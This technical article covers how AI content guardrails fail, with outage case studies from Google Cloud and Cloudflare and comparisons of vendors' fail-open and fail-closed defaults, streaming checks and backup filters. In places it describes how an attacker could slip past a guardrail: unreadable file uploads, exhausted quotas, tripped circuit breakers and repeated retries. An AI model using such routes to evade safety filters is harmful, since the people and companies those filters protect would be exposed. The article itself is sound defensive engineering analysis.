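When a browser gets no answer to a certificate revocation check, an attack is about 1,000 times as likely as before, but 99.9% of missing answers still have nothing to do with an attack. If the browser fails open, the check slows every connection without stopping an attacker who can block the request. It can still help against someone who has a stolen certificate but can't block the request.

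Chrome largely stopped checking online whether certificates had been revoked and began sending users' computers a short list of important revoked certificates in advance. Firefox later adopted a compressed list that covers far more of them. An attacker on the hotel Wi-Fi can't remove a list already on the victim's laptop. The list may be out of date, but the browser no longer needs an answer at the moment of the attack.

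The half-hour guardrail breakdown let two harmful messages through, but attackers who can cause such a breakdown, or merely learn about it, can send thousands in the same time. A company that wants its guardrail to fail open should therefore first find out whether users can make it fail.

### Google Cloud in June 2025

Google Cloud had an outage on 12 June 2025 because its Service Control system crashed. Service Control checks requests against Google's policies, including customer usage quotas. Ventrata, a company whose checkout and payments were affected, reproduces Google's full incident report on its status page, *Google Cloud APIs Degradation* (2025).

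Google added new quota checks to Service Control on 29 May. It rolled out the update region by region, but the faulty code never ran during the rollout because no policy used it yet. At about 10:45 Pacific time on 12 June, a policy change with blank fields entered the database, and Google's systems copied it around the world within seconds. Service Control tried to read the blank fields, crashed, restarted and crashed again in every region.

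Google's engineers found the cause within 10 minutes and had switched off the faulty check everywhere within 40. Smaller regions started to recover first. In the large region us-central1, so many copies of Service Control restarted at once that they overloaded the database they depended on, and full recovery took up to 2 hours and 40 minutes. The outage had also taken down the infrastructure for Google's status page, so Google posted its first notice about an hour after the crashes began.

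A shorter report from Google (2025) put the total duration at three hours. The affected products included Gmail, cloud storage and an API for Google's Gemini AI models, but rented machines that were already running kept working. Some services took longer to recover. One that runs AI models for customers returned to normal only at 18:18, about seven and a half hours after the start, according to Pingoru's *Multiple GCP products are experiencing Service issues* (2025). Google's customers also had outages. GitLab's *Incident Review* reports that GitLab's website hosting service went down completely because it depended on Google's storage.

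According to Google's account, the program crashed on a bad quota rule because it lacked error handling, not because anyone had decided that such a rule should stop Gmail. Requests that needed the program's approval then failed. Google ended the outage by bypassing the quota check, which amounts to manually making it fail open.

Google promised to divide Service Control into isolated parts and make it fail open, so that it can still serve requests when one of its checks fails. It also promised to spread data changes gradually and improve error handling.

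Failing open makes sense for quotas. If the check is down for three hours, some customers may exceed their computing limits, and Google can probably bill them for the excess later. Letting requests through without checking whether the sender has permission to read the data would be much more serious. In its report, Google says that its management systems check authorisation as well as quotas, but doesn't say which checks within Service Control will fail open.

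### Cloudflare in November and December 2025

Cloudflare, whose AI gateway fails open in some settings, had an outage on 18 November 2025. The company also protects websites, and its Bot Management service scores each visitor's request to help customers block automated traffic.

Cloudflare (2025) explained the cause the same day. Bot Management uses a file of traits that help it recognise bots, and Cloudflare distributes a new version every few minutes. A change to database permissions added duplicate entries to the file, which normally listed about 60 traits, and pushed it over the software's limit of 200. The software crashed, and visitors to Cloudflare customers' websites saw error pages.

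For a while, the network kept recovering and failing because some versions of the file were good and others were bad. Cloudflare's engineers first suspected an attack. The outage began at 11:20 UTC, traffic was mostly flowing again by 14:30, and the last services recovered at 17:06. In a later post, the company gave the duration as about two hours and ten minutes.

Different parts of Cloudflare's network failed in different ways.

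| Part of the network | What happened |
|---|---|
| New traffic-routing software | Error pages for all traffic that needed a bot score |
| Old traffic-routing software | No errors, but every request got a bot score of zero |
| Access, which controls logins to companies' applications | Most new logins failed, and existing sessions continued |
| Email Security | Email kept arriving, with less accurate spam detection |

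The old software let requests continue with a score of zero instead of a real one. Customers' blocking rules treated zero as a bot's score, so those customers turned away large numbers of genuine visitors even though the software appeared to fail open. A check that fails should return a value that no other program will treat as a verdict. OpenAI's guardrail library has the reverse problem by default, because a failure looks like a clean result.

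Access is the table's strongest case for failing closed. For a little under two hours, most employees who tried to log in got an error page, but none of them reached an internal application without proving who they were. Email failed open with weaker spam detection, and Cloudflare reported no critical effect on customers.

The outage also disabled Turnstile, which distinguishes people from bots. Cloudflare's own login page used Turnstile, so most customers could not log in to change their settings. Some organisations bypassed Cloudflare entirely. Krebs on Security (2025) published questions for them to ask afterwards, including who had approved the emergency changes and whether anyone had set up new services "just for now". Making a check fail closed doesn't guarantee that everything goes through it, because people under pressure find workarounds and may forget to undo them.

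Cloudflare had another outage on 5 December, which lasted about 25 minutes and affected customers who accounted for 28% of the web traffic it handles (Cloudflare, 2025). The company had been strengthening its firewall against a newly disclosed flaw in React, a tool for building websites. During this work, engineers used an emergency switch to turn off a rule for an internal testing tool. Nobody had used the switch on that type of rule before, and it triggered an error that had been in the code, unnoticed, for years.

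In November, Cloudflare promised only to review how its systems fail. On 5 December, it announced that it was replacing "incorrectly applied hard-fail logic" across its critical systems. If a configuration file was corrupt, the software would use an earlier good version or pass traffic without a score. Some services would probably let customers choose between failing open and failing closed. Two weeks later, the company wrote in *Code Orange* (2025) that the failure of its bot module should not have stopped traffic by default.

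In May 2026, Cloudflare announced that it had finished the work. Its systems now use the last good configuration where they can, which the company calls "fail stale". If there isn't one, they fail open or closed depending on whether reduced service is better than none. Bot Management would reject a bad file and keep using the old one. It would fail open only if the old file was missing.

Failing stale, which means continuing to use the last working version, is often better than failing open or closed. A bot detector using this morning's file will miss some new bots, but it will still catch most of the old ones without turning real visitors away. This works when a bad update causes the failure, but not when the checking program itself is down or overloaded.

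Failing open also seems right for bot detection, because most websites can tolerate a few hours of extra bots. The firewall is a harder case because, in December, Cloudflare was trying to protect websites from a flaw that attackers already knew about. If the firewall had let all traffic through unchecked for 25 minutes, attackers could have broken into some of those sites and stayed there long after the firewall recovered. Letting customers choose is sensible here, since a bank and a recipe site may want different defaults.

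Both companies moved towards failing open soon after outages that embarrassed them publicly. If their checks had failed open instead, any attacks that got through might never have been discovered. Because of this asymmetry, which Saltzer and Schroeder described, the companies' decisions are better evidence about the harm from downtime than about the harm from unchecked traffic.

### What the standards require

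NIST, the US standards institute, covers failure in several parts of its main catalogue of security controls. The "fail secure" control requires that a breakdown in a device at the boundary of a network, such as a firewall, not let unauthorised information in or out, which means failing closed. Another control, "fail in known state", requires an organisation to decide in advance which state a system will fail into, but lets the organisation choose that state. A third, "fail-safe procedures", also leaves the choice to the organisation, and the possible steps range from shutting down to doing nothing.

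A guardrail resembles a boundary device because it stands between users and the model, so a security team could reasonably apply the "fail secure" control to it. However, NIST wrote that control with networks in mind, and a guardrail that fails closed, unlike a firewall, can cut off someone in a crisis mid-conversation.

Massacci found the same gap in guidance for industrial systems. A catalogue from the US Department of Homeland Security required organisations to select "an appropriate failure mode", such as fail open or fail closed, but didn't explain how to choose. NIST's guide to industrial control systems discussed at length how to restrict access, but said little about fail-safe procedures except that they should exist.

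OWASP, a nonprofit that works on software security, tells developers to fail closed. The 2025 edition of its Top 10, a list of the most serious risks to web applications, has a new category called "Mishandling of Exceptional Conditions", which includes failing open. OWASP advises undoing every part of a transaction that hits an error midway. If a bank's software takes money from one account and crashes before paying it into another, it should return the money and start again. This advice suits transactions because returning to the starting point is safe. The equivalent for a chatbot is to withhold the answer, which is safe for some users but not for others.

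Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems, such as some of those used in hiring or credit decisions, to be as resilient as possible to errors and faults. Developers may achieve this through redundancy, including "backup or fail-safe plans". The article doesn't specify whether a system should stop or continue when a safety check fails. One of the Act's recitals, which explain the law but aren't binding, describes fail-safe plans as ways for a system to interrupt its operation safely. That leans towards failing closed, although the recital is about the AI system as a whole and not a separate filter.

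A company whose guardrail fails open can therefore probably satisfy Article 15 and NIST's "known state" control if it has planned for the failure, but it would go against OWASP's advice. It would also fall short of "fail secure" if its auditors treat the guardrail as a boundary device. A company that never chose a failure default, as seems to have happened with Google's quota check, would have trouble satisfying any of them.

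## When the filter gives no verdict, or gives it late

If a company doesn't choose what happens when its guardrail fails, it gets the vendor's default. Vendors disagree about the right default, and Google documents opposite ones for the same guardrail in two of its services. Even a strict setting may cover only some of the ways a check can fail. When answers are streamed, a correct verdict can also arrive after the user has read the answer.

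### Why a guardrail may return nothing

A verdict can go missing for many reasons besides a crash:

- The check takes too long. Fiddler, whose guardrails plug into other companies' AI gateways, allows 12 seconds by default and 60 at most.
- The customer has used up a quota. AWS's *ApplyGuardrail* lists the errors that Amazon's guardrail service can return in place of a verdict, including 429 for too many requests and 503 for an unavailable service.
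- The guardrail has lost a permission. On Databricks, a data and AI platform, a customer's own checking model runs under its owner's identity. If the owner loses access to the underlying model, perhaps after changing jobs, the check fails.
- The classifier's reply is unreadable. Some guard models write out their reasoning first and may never reach a clear verdict.
- The guardrail can't read the content. Google's Model Armor doesn't screen PDFs and other uploaded files on Google's model platform.
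- There is too much text. Fiddler scans up to 50,000 characters per request by default.
- The region lacks the service. Google's model platform operates in some regions where Model Armor doesn't.

Users can cause some of these failures deliberately. If a product lets through whatever its guardrail can't read, an attacker doesn't have to wait for an outage and can bypass the guardrail on every attempt by attaching an unreadable PDF. Similarly, an attacker on hotel Wi-Fi could always block a browser's certificate check. Someone who sends enough messages may exhaust the guardrail's quota and leave other users' messages unchecked too.

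Rejecting everything the guardrail can't read would harm honest users. An accountant who works with PDF invoices would find the product useless every day, not just during outages. Google Cloud tells developers to send documents to Model Armor directly, outside the model platform. This takes extra programming, but it lets the accountant use the product while the files still get checked.

Length limits also affect some users far more than others. Fifty thousand characters is roughly 8,000 words of English, and a coding assistant can exceed that by reading a few files. Fiddler scans the newest text first, so by default the oldest text can go through unscanned, although Fiddler blocks tool calls that don't fit. Its strict setting treats exceeding the limit as a failed check and blocks the request, so people with the longest conversations would get the most refusals, whatever they were talking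 about.

### Vendors' failure defaults

Microsoft's standard filter fails open, returning the unchecked answer with HTTP status code 200, like any other answer. Microsoft's *Content filtering overview* advises developers to look for an error object in the filter results with the message "The contents are not filtered". A program that looks only for blocks will treat the answer as clean. Checking for the error as well lets the program withhold the answer, so the product can fail closed even though the filter fails open.

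On its model platform, Google skips the Model Armor guardrail and continues with the request if the guardrail is unreachable, has an internal error or doesn't exist in the region. This happens even if the customer has chosen "inspect and block", so an outage at Google leaves the customer's product running unchecked. But a configuration problem, such as a missing template, a missing permission or an exhausted quota, still produces an error and can stop the product.

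Google made the opposite choice for Discovery Engine, which developers use to build search tools and assistants. According to Google Cloud's *Discovery Engine V1BETA API*, last updated in June 2026, the service fails closed if the failure mode is left unspecified. If a company uses both services, a single Model Armor outage could cause its search assistant to reject every request while its chatbot answers without a check.

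OpenAI's Guardrails library also continues by default, in what OpenAI calls "Fail-Safe Mode". TrueFoundry, which sells a gateway between applications and AI models, uses similar language. Its customers choose among three strategies:

| Strategy | When the guardrail finds a violation | When the guardrail fails |
|---|---|---|
| Enforce | Block | Block |
| Enforce But Ignore On Error | Block | Let through |
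| Audit | Let through and log | Let through |

TrueFoundry calls "Enforce But Ignore On Error" the "safest default" because an outage at the guardrail's provider won't break the customer's app. It is the safest choice for keeping the app running, but it lets answers through unchecked during the outage, so it isn't the safest choice for people those answers could harm.

LiteLLM, a gateway that connects applications to many companies' models, rejects requests when a guardrail fails. LiteLLM's *[BETA] Generic Guardrail API* says this is because a guardrail is usually a security control, and advises customers to fail open only if they value availability over security. AISIX, another gateway, switched from failing open to failing closed in version 0.11.0, according to *Guardrail Behavior*.

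Amazon's ApplyGuardrail leaves the developer to decide what happens when a call returns an error. The product fails open if the program catches the error and continues, and fails closed if the program stops. A developer who writes a general instruction to ignore errors may make the product fail open without noticing. Amazon uses code 400 for both an exceeded service quota and a badly formed request, so the program has to check the error's name to tell them apart.

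Mozilla.ai's any-guardrail library gives developers a common way to run different guard models. According to *gpt-oss-safeguard*, which covers one of these models, the library marks content as invalid and adds a "parse_failure" label if it can't find a verdict in the model's reply. Without that label, the result would look the same as a real violation, so a company that ignores the label could overestimate how much harmful content its users send.

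The table compares these defaults and shows what a developer can do about them.

| Product | Default when the check fails | How to change the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's standard filter | Request completes with an error note | Withhold answers that carry the note |
| Google's Model Armor on the model platform | Request continues | Call Model Armor directly and handle its errors |
| Google's Model Armor in Discovery Engine | Request rejected | Set the failure mode to open |
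| OpenAI's Guardrails library | Request continues as if clean | Turn on strict mode |
| Amazon's ApplyGuardrail | Program receives an error | Write the chosen default into the program |
| LiteLLM's gateway | Request rejected | Loosen one or both failure settings |
| TrueFoundry's gateway | Depends on the strategy; the recommended one lets requests through | Choose "Enforce" |
| Mozilla.ai's any-guardrail, with gpt-oss-safeguard | Unreadable reply counts as a violation | Look for the "parse_failure" label |
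| AISIX's gateway | Request rejected since version 0.11.0 | Set "fail_open" to true |
| Fiddler's guardrail | Request continues after an internal failure | Set "failure_mode" to closed |

### Failures that a strict setting misses

When one company's guardrail runs inside another company's gateway, each may have its own failure default. LiteLLM has two relevant settings. One covers a guardrail that LiteLLM can't reach, for example because of a timeout, and the other covers every error, including garbled replies. Both are strict by default. But a customer who adds Fiddler's guardrail can still end up with unchecked requests:

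1. LiteLLM sends a prompt to Fiddler.
2. One of Fiddler's detectors times out.
3. Fiddler's default is to fail open, so it returns code 200 and a normal reply.
4. LiteLLM has received a valid reply, so it forwards the prompt to the model.

LiteLLM's strict settings never take effect because LiteLLM detects no failure. Fiddler says it keeps the fail-open default for backward compatibility and recommends the fail-closed setting for security-sensitive products.

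A fail-open setting can also cover more than the customer intended. When NeuralTrust's guardrail is set to fail open, it lets requests through on any reply other than code 200. That includes 401 and 403, which usually mean a bad key or a missing permission, and 429, which means too many requests. An expired key would therefore turn off screening until someone replaced it. LiteLLM's narrower setting is better for a company that only wants to keep running during outages, because it lets requests through when the guardrail is unreachable but still rejects them when the key is wrong.

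Some content never reaches the guardrail, so no failure setting applies to it. AISIX doesn't check files that users upload or download through its file service, even if every guardrail is set to fail closed, so a sentence that a keyword filter would block in a chat message passes through in a file. The usage log doesn't show that the check was missing. AISIX also relays binary data in live sessions without checking it, and Microsoft's filter doesn't cover audio models such as Whisper.

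Whether a guardrail checks a request can depend on the route the request takes. In AISIX, a developer can attach a guardrail to a model and then put that model in a group, but requests addressed to the group skip the guardrail even when that model answers them. LiteLLM's "pass-through" routes forward requests in the model provider's format. According to LiteLLM's *Guardrails on Pass-Through Endpoints*, guardrails are off on these routes unless the customer turns them on. A company that tests only its main route could miss either gap.

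Upgrades can change the failure default too. Older versions of AISIX ignored the "fail_open" setting for keyword and personal-data filters, which run inside the gateway and so can't lose their connection. Newer versions apply it when the gateway can't read the content, so a customer who set it to "true" on an older version will start letting unreadable requests through after the upgrade. LiteLLM versions before 1.91.0 accept a fail-open setting for general errors but ignore it. A company that chose to fail open on such a version might discover during an outage that its product still fails closed.

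In AISIX's detect-only mode, a guardrail never blocks harmful content, but AISIX still refuses a request it can't read unless the customer has also set the guardrail to fail open. LiteLLM's logging-only mode blocks nothing, but if the scan of the prompt fails or finds something harmful, LiteLLM skips the scan of the answer by default, according to LiteLLM's *Guardrails*. A company that uses this mode to estimate how often its model gives harmful answers would miss the answers to the most suspicious prompts.

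It can be hard to tell afterwards whether a check ran. *Testing Google Cloud Model Armor*, a guide from Promptfoo, which makes AI testing tools, warns that an ordinary answer without a block signal doesn't prove that Model Armor ran. If a developer calls Model Armor directly, the reply includes a separate status for the check. Promptfoo advises treating "partial" and "failure" as unknown results, not clean ones.

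LiteLLM and AISIX record requests that go through because a guardrail failed, so their customers can set up alerts. But on some routes, AISIX replaces characters it can't decode, scans what is left and records no failure, so an empty record doesn't prove that the guardrail read everything.

### How much an outage lets through

Suppose a product handles 30 million messages a month and its guardrail is down 0.1% of the time, or about 43 minutes. If traffic is steady, 30,000 messages arrive in that time. A fail-open product answers them unscreened, and a fail-closed product refuses them. The harm depends on how many of the 30,000 are harmful.

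| Share of messages that are harmful | Harmful messages let through if failing open | Harmless messages refused if failing closed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 3 | 29,997 |
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 29,700 |
| 1 in 10 | 3,000 | 27,000 |

If the normal rate of harmful messages is 1 in 10,000, the product gets 3,000 of them a month. A guardrail that catches 95% misses about 150 even when it is working. Three more during an outage make little difference, so the company would prevent more harm by improving the classifier than by changing the failure default.

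That changes if people who want to misuse the product hear about the outage. If one message in ten is harmful, 3,000 harmful messages get through in 43 minutes, as many as the product normally receives in a month. People typing by hand are unlikely to send that many, but a single program could by sending about 70 requests a minute.

If a miss is 100 times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold rule favours failing open at the normal rate of harmful messages and failing closed once that rate exceeds about 1%. The designer has to set the default without knowing what the rate will be during an outage. The cause of the outage gives some indication. A flood of odd requests that exhausts the guardrail's quota is more suspicious than a power cut at a data centre.

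The same 0.1% could also be scattered across the month, with one check in 1,000 timing out. Failing closed then does little harm, since a user who gets an error can usually try again. Failing open is riskier than the low rate suggests, because an attacker can send the same request repeatedly. After 1,000 attempts, there is a 63% chance at least one went unchecked (1 − 0.999^1,000). The main model might still refuse the request, and limiting repeated requests would make the attack harder.

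The gateway can also retry a failed check before the failure default applies. LiteLLM lets customers add up to five retries, each with the full time limit. With a five-second limit, the total wait could reach 10 seconds with one retry and 30 with five. If each attempt failed independently 0.1% of the time, one retry would cut failed checks from 30,000 a month to about 30. Real failures tend to cluster, so retries would probably help less than that, and they add load to a guardrail that may already be overloaded. LiteLLM doesn't retry when the guardrail refuses the connection, because such a service rarely recovers in time.

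Failing closed also adds the guardrail's downtime to the model's, as with Kubernetes webhooks. If each works 99.9% of the time and they fail independently, monthly downtime rises from about 43 minutes to about 86. The increase is smaller if the two tend to fail together, for example because they share a data centre, and zero if they always do. The failure default makes a difference only when the guardrail fails while the model is still working, so a company should measure how often that happens.

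A check on an answer runs after the model has generated it. If the check gives no verdict, LiteLLM's strict default replaces the answer with an error. The company still pays for the answer that nobody sees, and pays again if the user retries.

### Checking an answer while the user reads it

Most chatbots stream their answers, so the guardrail has to check text that the model is still writing. It can hold the text back until the check is complete (buffering) or check it while the user is already reading.

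For example, a model might write a 3,000-character answer at 400 characters a second, with the harmful part starting just after character 1,000. Each filter check takes half a second.

| When the guardrail checks the text | First text appears | What the user receives |
|---|---|---|
| After the whole answer, before delivery | After 8 seconds | Nothing |
| In segments of 400 characters, before delivery | After 1.5 seconds | 800 harmless characters |
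| During delivery, with a verdict within 1,000 characters | Almost at once | Up to about 2,000 characters, including harmful text |
| After delivery | Almost at once | All 3,000 characters |

When the gateway Bifrost uses Microsoft's content safety service, it buffers the whole answer, which gives the guardrail the full context but makes the user wait longest. Microsoft's standard filter and Amazon's default mode check the answer in segments. A segment can look harmless even when the whole answer is harmful. For example, a detector that reads segments separately may miss a credit card number split across two of them, so the guardrail should keep some of the earlier text for the next check.

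Microsoft and Amazon also offer asynchronous modes, which deliver text immediately and check it in the background. In *Content streaming*, Microsoft promises a signal within about 1,000 characters of the harmful content. In one of its sample responses, a user asks for the lyrics of "Hey Jude". When the filter stops the stream, it has covered 991 characters of text, all of which the user may have received. AWS's *Configure streaming response behavior to filter content* gives no such limit for Amazon's asynchronous mode, which blocks further text as soon as the guardrail finds something inappropriate.

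Asynchronous filtering has become easier to turn on. In November 2023, Microsoft limited it to trusted customers who applied and were approved, because users might see harmful text before the filter acted. All customers can now configure it themselves. Microsoft recommends the default mode for chatbots that serve the public in regulated industries, and the asynchronous mode for uses such as internal programming tools. The asynchronous mode also reports how far the filter has read, so a program could display only the text that has passed, but this would bring back the delay the mode is meant to avoid.

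Some guardrails check a streamed answer only after the user has received it. In LiteLLM's default streaming mode, the model's first text reaches the user in about a second, but Fiddler can't start checking the answer until it is complete. If Fiddler then finds a leaked password, the user gets an error message but has already received the password. LiteLLM has an experimental mode that withholds text until the guardrail has scanned it. In Fiddler's tests, that mode cut answers short and ended with a connection error, so Fiddler recommends turning off streaming where enforcement must be reliable.

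TrueFoundry skips output guardrails on streamed answers because the guardrails need the complete text. The application turns on streaming with a single field in each request, so a developer who uses it to make a chatbot feel faster also turns off the check on its answers, even under the "Enforce" strategy. According to Promptfoo, Model Armor's integration with Google's model platform doesn't support streaming, so developers can't rely on it for answers they stream there.

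A late verdict on the prompt is easier to handle. LiteLLM can check the prompt while the model is working and hold the answer until the check finishes. TrueFoundry cancels the model's work if the prompt fails. Either check adds little or no delay if it finishes before the model does. But TrueFoundry also says in its documentation that input guardrails always finish before the model starts, which contradicts its description of parallel checks. A customer should test whether any text can reach the user before the prompt has passed.

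Buffering needs its own failure default because an answer can be too long to hold. For guardrails with adjustable limits, AISIX holds up to 262,144 bytes by default, about a quarter of a million English characters, and blocks anything longer. A customer can choose to release long answers instead, but AISIX then sends the withheld text without a full check and doesn't record a bypass. If AISIX has held back a streamed answer and finds nothing it can scan, it blocks the answer even if the customer has chosen to fail open.

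### What withdrawing text can undo

A late verdict can stop the rest of an answer, and the application can remove what is already on the screen. Microsoft recommends this for its asynchronous mode, but the developer has to build it. A model that writes 400 characters a second produces 1,000 characters, or about 170 words, in 2.5 seconds, while someone reading 240 words a minute needs roughly 40 seconds to read them. If the verdict comes quickly, the application can remove most of the text before anyone has read it. This helps someone who never wanted to see the text, such as a child who gets a graphic description of violence.

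Withdrawing harmful text is much less effective against someone who asked for it, because that person can record the screen or use a program that saves every character on arrival. Dangerous instructions therefore need buffering, even if honest users have to wait longer. Withdrawal also comes too late if another program has already acted on the text, for example if a voice assistant has read it aloud or an agent has run a command from it.

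If a customer service chatbot shows one customer another's address, removing it a few seconds later doesn't undo the disclosure. Amazon's guardrails can normally mask personal data like this, but not in asynchronous mode, so a company that relies on masking has to use the slower synchronous mode.

Microsoft promises to defend customers against some copyright claims over its models' output, but warns that the promise may not cover material the filter flags only after delivery. A company that uses asynchronous filtering to make its chatbot faster may therefore take on a legal risk that Microsoft would otherwise have carried.

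Removal also depends on the application recognising the signal to remove text. In the case Eley reported, asynchronous answers broke off with the label "stop", so an application waiting for a filter label would have left the text on the screen.

Text that disappears without explanation can itself cause harm. Someone who has just written about wanting to die and sees the reply vanish may take it as a rejection. The application should replace the reply with a prepared message that gives a crisis contact. It can show this message without waiting for the model or the guardrail.

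## Backup filters, reduced service and testing

A product whose guardrail fails has options besides refusing every request or checking none. It can retry the check, use a second filter, switch off its riskiest features, or scan the unscreened messages later. Engineers at Amazon, Google and Microsoft wrote the best guidance on these designs, but they wrote it for online services in general, so applying it to guardrails takes some interpretation.

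### A time limit and one retry

A program that calls a guardrail needs a limit on how long it waits. AWS's *Timeouts, retries, and backoff with jitter* recommends first choosing an acceptable share of healthy calls to abandon, such as 0.1%. If 99.9% of a guardrail's checks finish within 0.8 seconds, the limit should be 0.8 seconds. With one immediate retry, the user waits at most 1.6 seconds for the check.

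According to Databricks' *Configure guardrails for Unity AI Gateway endpoints*, the gateway blocks a request if a guardrail call fails, times out or returns an unreadable response. It allows up to two attempts, each with a 15-second limit, so a user may wait 30 seconds for an error.

Long time limits can also spread a failure to other users. Google's *Addressing Cascading Failures* gives the example of a service that receives 1,000 requests a second and can work on 1,000 at once. Each request normally takes 0.1 seconds, so about 100 are in progress at any time. If 5% of requests hang and the limit is 100 seconds, the hanging requests need 5,000 slots, and about 80% of all requests fail. A 30-second limit would still require 1,500 slots, but a one-second limit would require only 50, and other users would be unaffected.

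A time limit can also be too short. One AWS engineer describes a limit of about 20 milliseconds that caused a few failures after each software release, because the first call from a new server also had to set up a secure connection. A fail-open guardrail with this fault would let some messages through unchecked after every update. Opening the connections before the server receives traffic solves the problem.

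Retries help with brief, random faults, but they make an overload worse. In AWS's example, a chain of five services that each try three times multiplies the load on the database at the end by 243. If an app, a gateway and a guardrail service each try twice, the model behind the guardrail gets eight calls for one message. AWS therefore recommends retrying at only one point in the chain. Google also suggests capping total retries, for example at 60 a minute for each running copy of a program.

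### Circuit breakers

If the guardrail is down for half an hour, trying it again for every message wastes time. A circuit breaker is code that stops calling a service after repeated failures. Microsoft's *Circuit Breaker pattern* describes three states, shown here for a guardrail with invented settings:

1. **Closed:** Messages go to the guardrail as usual, and the breaker counts failures.
2. **Open:** After 20 failures in 10 seconds, the breaker stops calling the guardrail for 30 seconds. The product goes straight to its backup plan.
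3. **Half-open:** The breaker tries the guardrail with a few messages. If they all get verdicts, it closes. If any check fails, it opens for another 30 seconds.

Users no longer wait for a check that will probably fail, and the guardrail can recover without a flood of requests.

A circuit breaker's "open" and "closed" states are easy to confuse with failing open and closed. An open breaker means only that the product has stopped calling the guardrail. The product may then refuse messages, let them through or use another filter. AWS's *REL05-BP01 Implement graceful degradation to transform applicable hard dependencies into soft dependencies* also uses "closed" for the state that Microsoft calls open.

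AWS engineer Brooker (2022) points out in *Will circuit breakers solve my problems?* that a breaker can turn a partial failure into a complete one. The example is a database split alphabetically by customer name. If only the section for A to H is overloaded, an open breaker also cuts off customers such as Jane and Tracy, whose sections still work. Similarly, if one of a guardrail's ten servers crashes and the breaker opens, 90% of messages lose a check that was still working.

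Opening the breaker is dangerous if the backup plan is to let messages through. An attacker who knows that unreadable files count as failures could send 20 of them and switch off the check for everyone. The breaker should therefore ignore failures that a user can cause, or require failures from many accounts before it opens.

### A small classifier as a backup

The backup can be a second filter. A small classifier on the company's own servers can respond quickly and doesn't need the guardrail vendor's network, but it has to detect the right things. *Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction* compared two very small classifiers, both versions of Llama Prompt Guard 2, with its own guard model.

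*Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction* (2026) gives F1 scores, on a scale of 0 to 100, for three sets of prompts.

| Model | AEGIS2.0 | WildGuard | ToxicChat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt Guard 2, 22 million parameters | 8 | 33 | 32 |
| Prompt Guard 2, 86 million parameters | 9 | 41 | 34 |
| LR-Guard trained on WildGuard data, 8 billion parameters | 82 | 89 | 69 |

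Small classifiers may still be useful despite the small models' low scores. Prompt Guard is designed to detect attempts to manipulate a model, and many harmful prompts contain no such attempt. A company that used it as a backup for a self-harm filter would still have almost no protection. Kang and colleagues found that even the most advanced guard models performed much better on some categories than on others, so a company should test a backup separately on each category it must cover.

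Databricks lets customers add a backup model, which takes over when the main one returns error 429 (too many requests) or a server error. The documentation doesn't list a lost permission or an unreadable reply among the triggers, so those failures would presumably still block the request.

Amazon's engineers are sceptical of backups that rarely run. AWS's *Avoiding fallback in distributed systems* describes an outage of Amazon's shopping site in about 2001. The web servers got shipping times from a cache, a store of recent answers, and queried the main database directly if the cache failed. This worked for months. Then all the caches failed at around the same time, and the web servers sent so many queries that the database locked up. This took down the whole site and Amazon's warehouses worldwide, which needed the same database. Without this backup, customers would only have been unable to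 see shipping times.

AWS's remedy is to use the backup all the time. A company could run both filters on every message and randomly choose which verdict to act on, or do this for a small share of traffic to save money. It would then discover a broken backup during normal operation. But testing on a small share doesn't show whether the backup can handle all the traffic, so the company would also need a separate load test.

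If both filters run on everything and either can block, the second may also catch what the first misses, but it adds less if the two make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 language models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, against 33% expected by chance. More accurate models had more similar errors, even when they came from different companies. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the forecasting errors of models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

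*The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) cautions that models may agree more than chance predicts simply because some questions are harder than others. The reason matters little to a company with two filters, since a message that is hard for both will get past both. But none of these studies tested guardrails, so the overlap in what two real filters miss could be larger or smaller.

### Why two filters fail together

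If two filters fail independently and each is down 0.1% of the time, both are down at once for one millionth of the time (0.001 × 0.001). That is 2.6 seconds in a 30-day month, compared with 43 minutes for one filter.

Failures with a common cause quickly destroy this advantage. If q is the share of time each filter is down and b is the share of that downtime with a common cause, both are down for about

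b × q + ((1 − b) × q)²

of the time. The first term covers shared failures and the second covers coincidences.

| Share of downtime with a common cause | Both filters down per month |
|---|---|
| 0% | 2.6 seconds |
| 1% | 28 seconds |
| 10% | 4.4 minutes |
| 50% | 22 minutes |

At 10%, the two filters are down together about 100 times as often as they would be if they failed independently. A more reliable backup would hardly help, because nearly all of the remaining shared downtime comes from the first term. To reduce it, the company would have to remove the common cause.

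Two filters that share a cloud region can fail together. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* describes problems in its Northern Virginia region that lasted more than 14 hours on 19 and 20 October 2025. Errors in the DynamoDB database came first and lasted 2 hours and 52 minutes. If two filters had been down for that whole period because they depended on the database, their simultaneous downtime would have equalled what independent failures would produce in about 330 years.

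Running a backup filter in a different region doesn't always help. In Google's June 2025 outage, the same faulty policy data reached every region within seconds. Two filters from different vendors can also share a quota if both call the same underlying model through one account, and a flood of messages can then use up the quota for both. Databricks recommends using a single evaluator, the model that does the checking, for all guardrails of the same type so that the logs are in one place. However, a failure in that evaluator can then affect every product that uses it.

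No published study measures how often one guardrail fails, or how often two fail together. The closest evidence is about the services that run AI models. Ranganathan, Zhang and Wu (2025), in *Enhancing reliability in AI inference services*, analysed 156 serious incidents at Microsoft between April and June 2025. About 96% affected only one endpoint (an address at which a model is available), so a backup on another endpoint would usually have kept working. But all the incidents were rated severity 2 or 2.5, on a scale where 0 is the worst, so the sample is weak evidence about the largest outages, which are the most likely to take down both a filter and its backup.

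### Reduced service and later scanning

A product can also keep running with fewer features until the guardrail recovers.

| What the product switches off | What this prevents | Who loses most |
|---|---|---|
| File uploads | Hidden instructions and harmful content in unchecked files | People who work with documents |
| Tools | Harmful actions, such as sending an email | People in the middle of a task |
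| The strongest model | Help that only this model can give | People with difficult questions |

People can still type harmful requests in this mode and get harmful answers. Switching to a weaker model has the same limits as fallback after an alarm, and the weaker model also needs enough capacity for the extra traffic. Switching off an agent's tools halfway through a task can itself do damage, so the product may need to finish or undo the current step first.

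AWS treats reduced service as a business decision as well as a technical one, and recommends making the emergency path much simpler than the normal one. The response should also be proportionate to the problem. Google's engineers recall a YouTube outage in which a risky attempt to shed load caused a cascading failure. Similarly, switching models every time a guardrail is slow for five seconds could cause more trouble than the delay itself.

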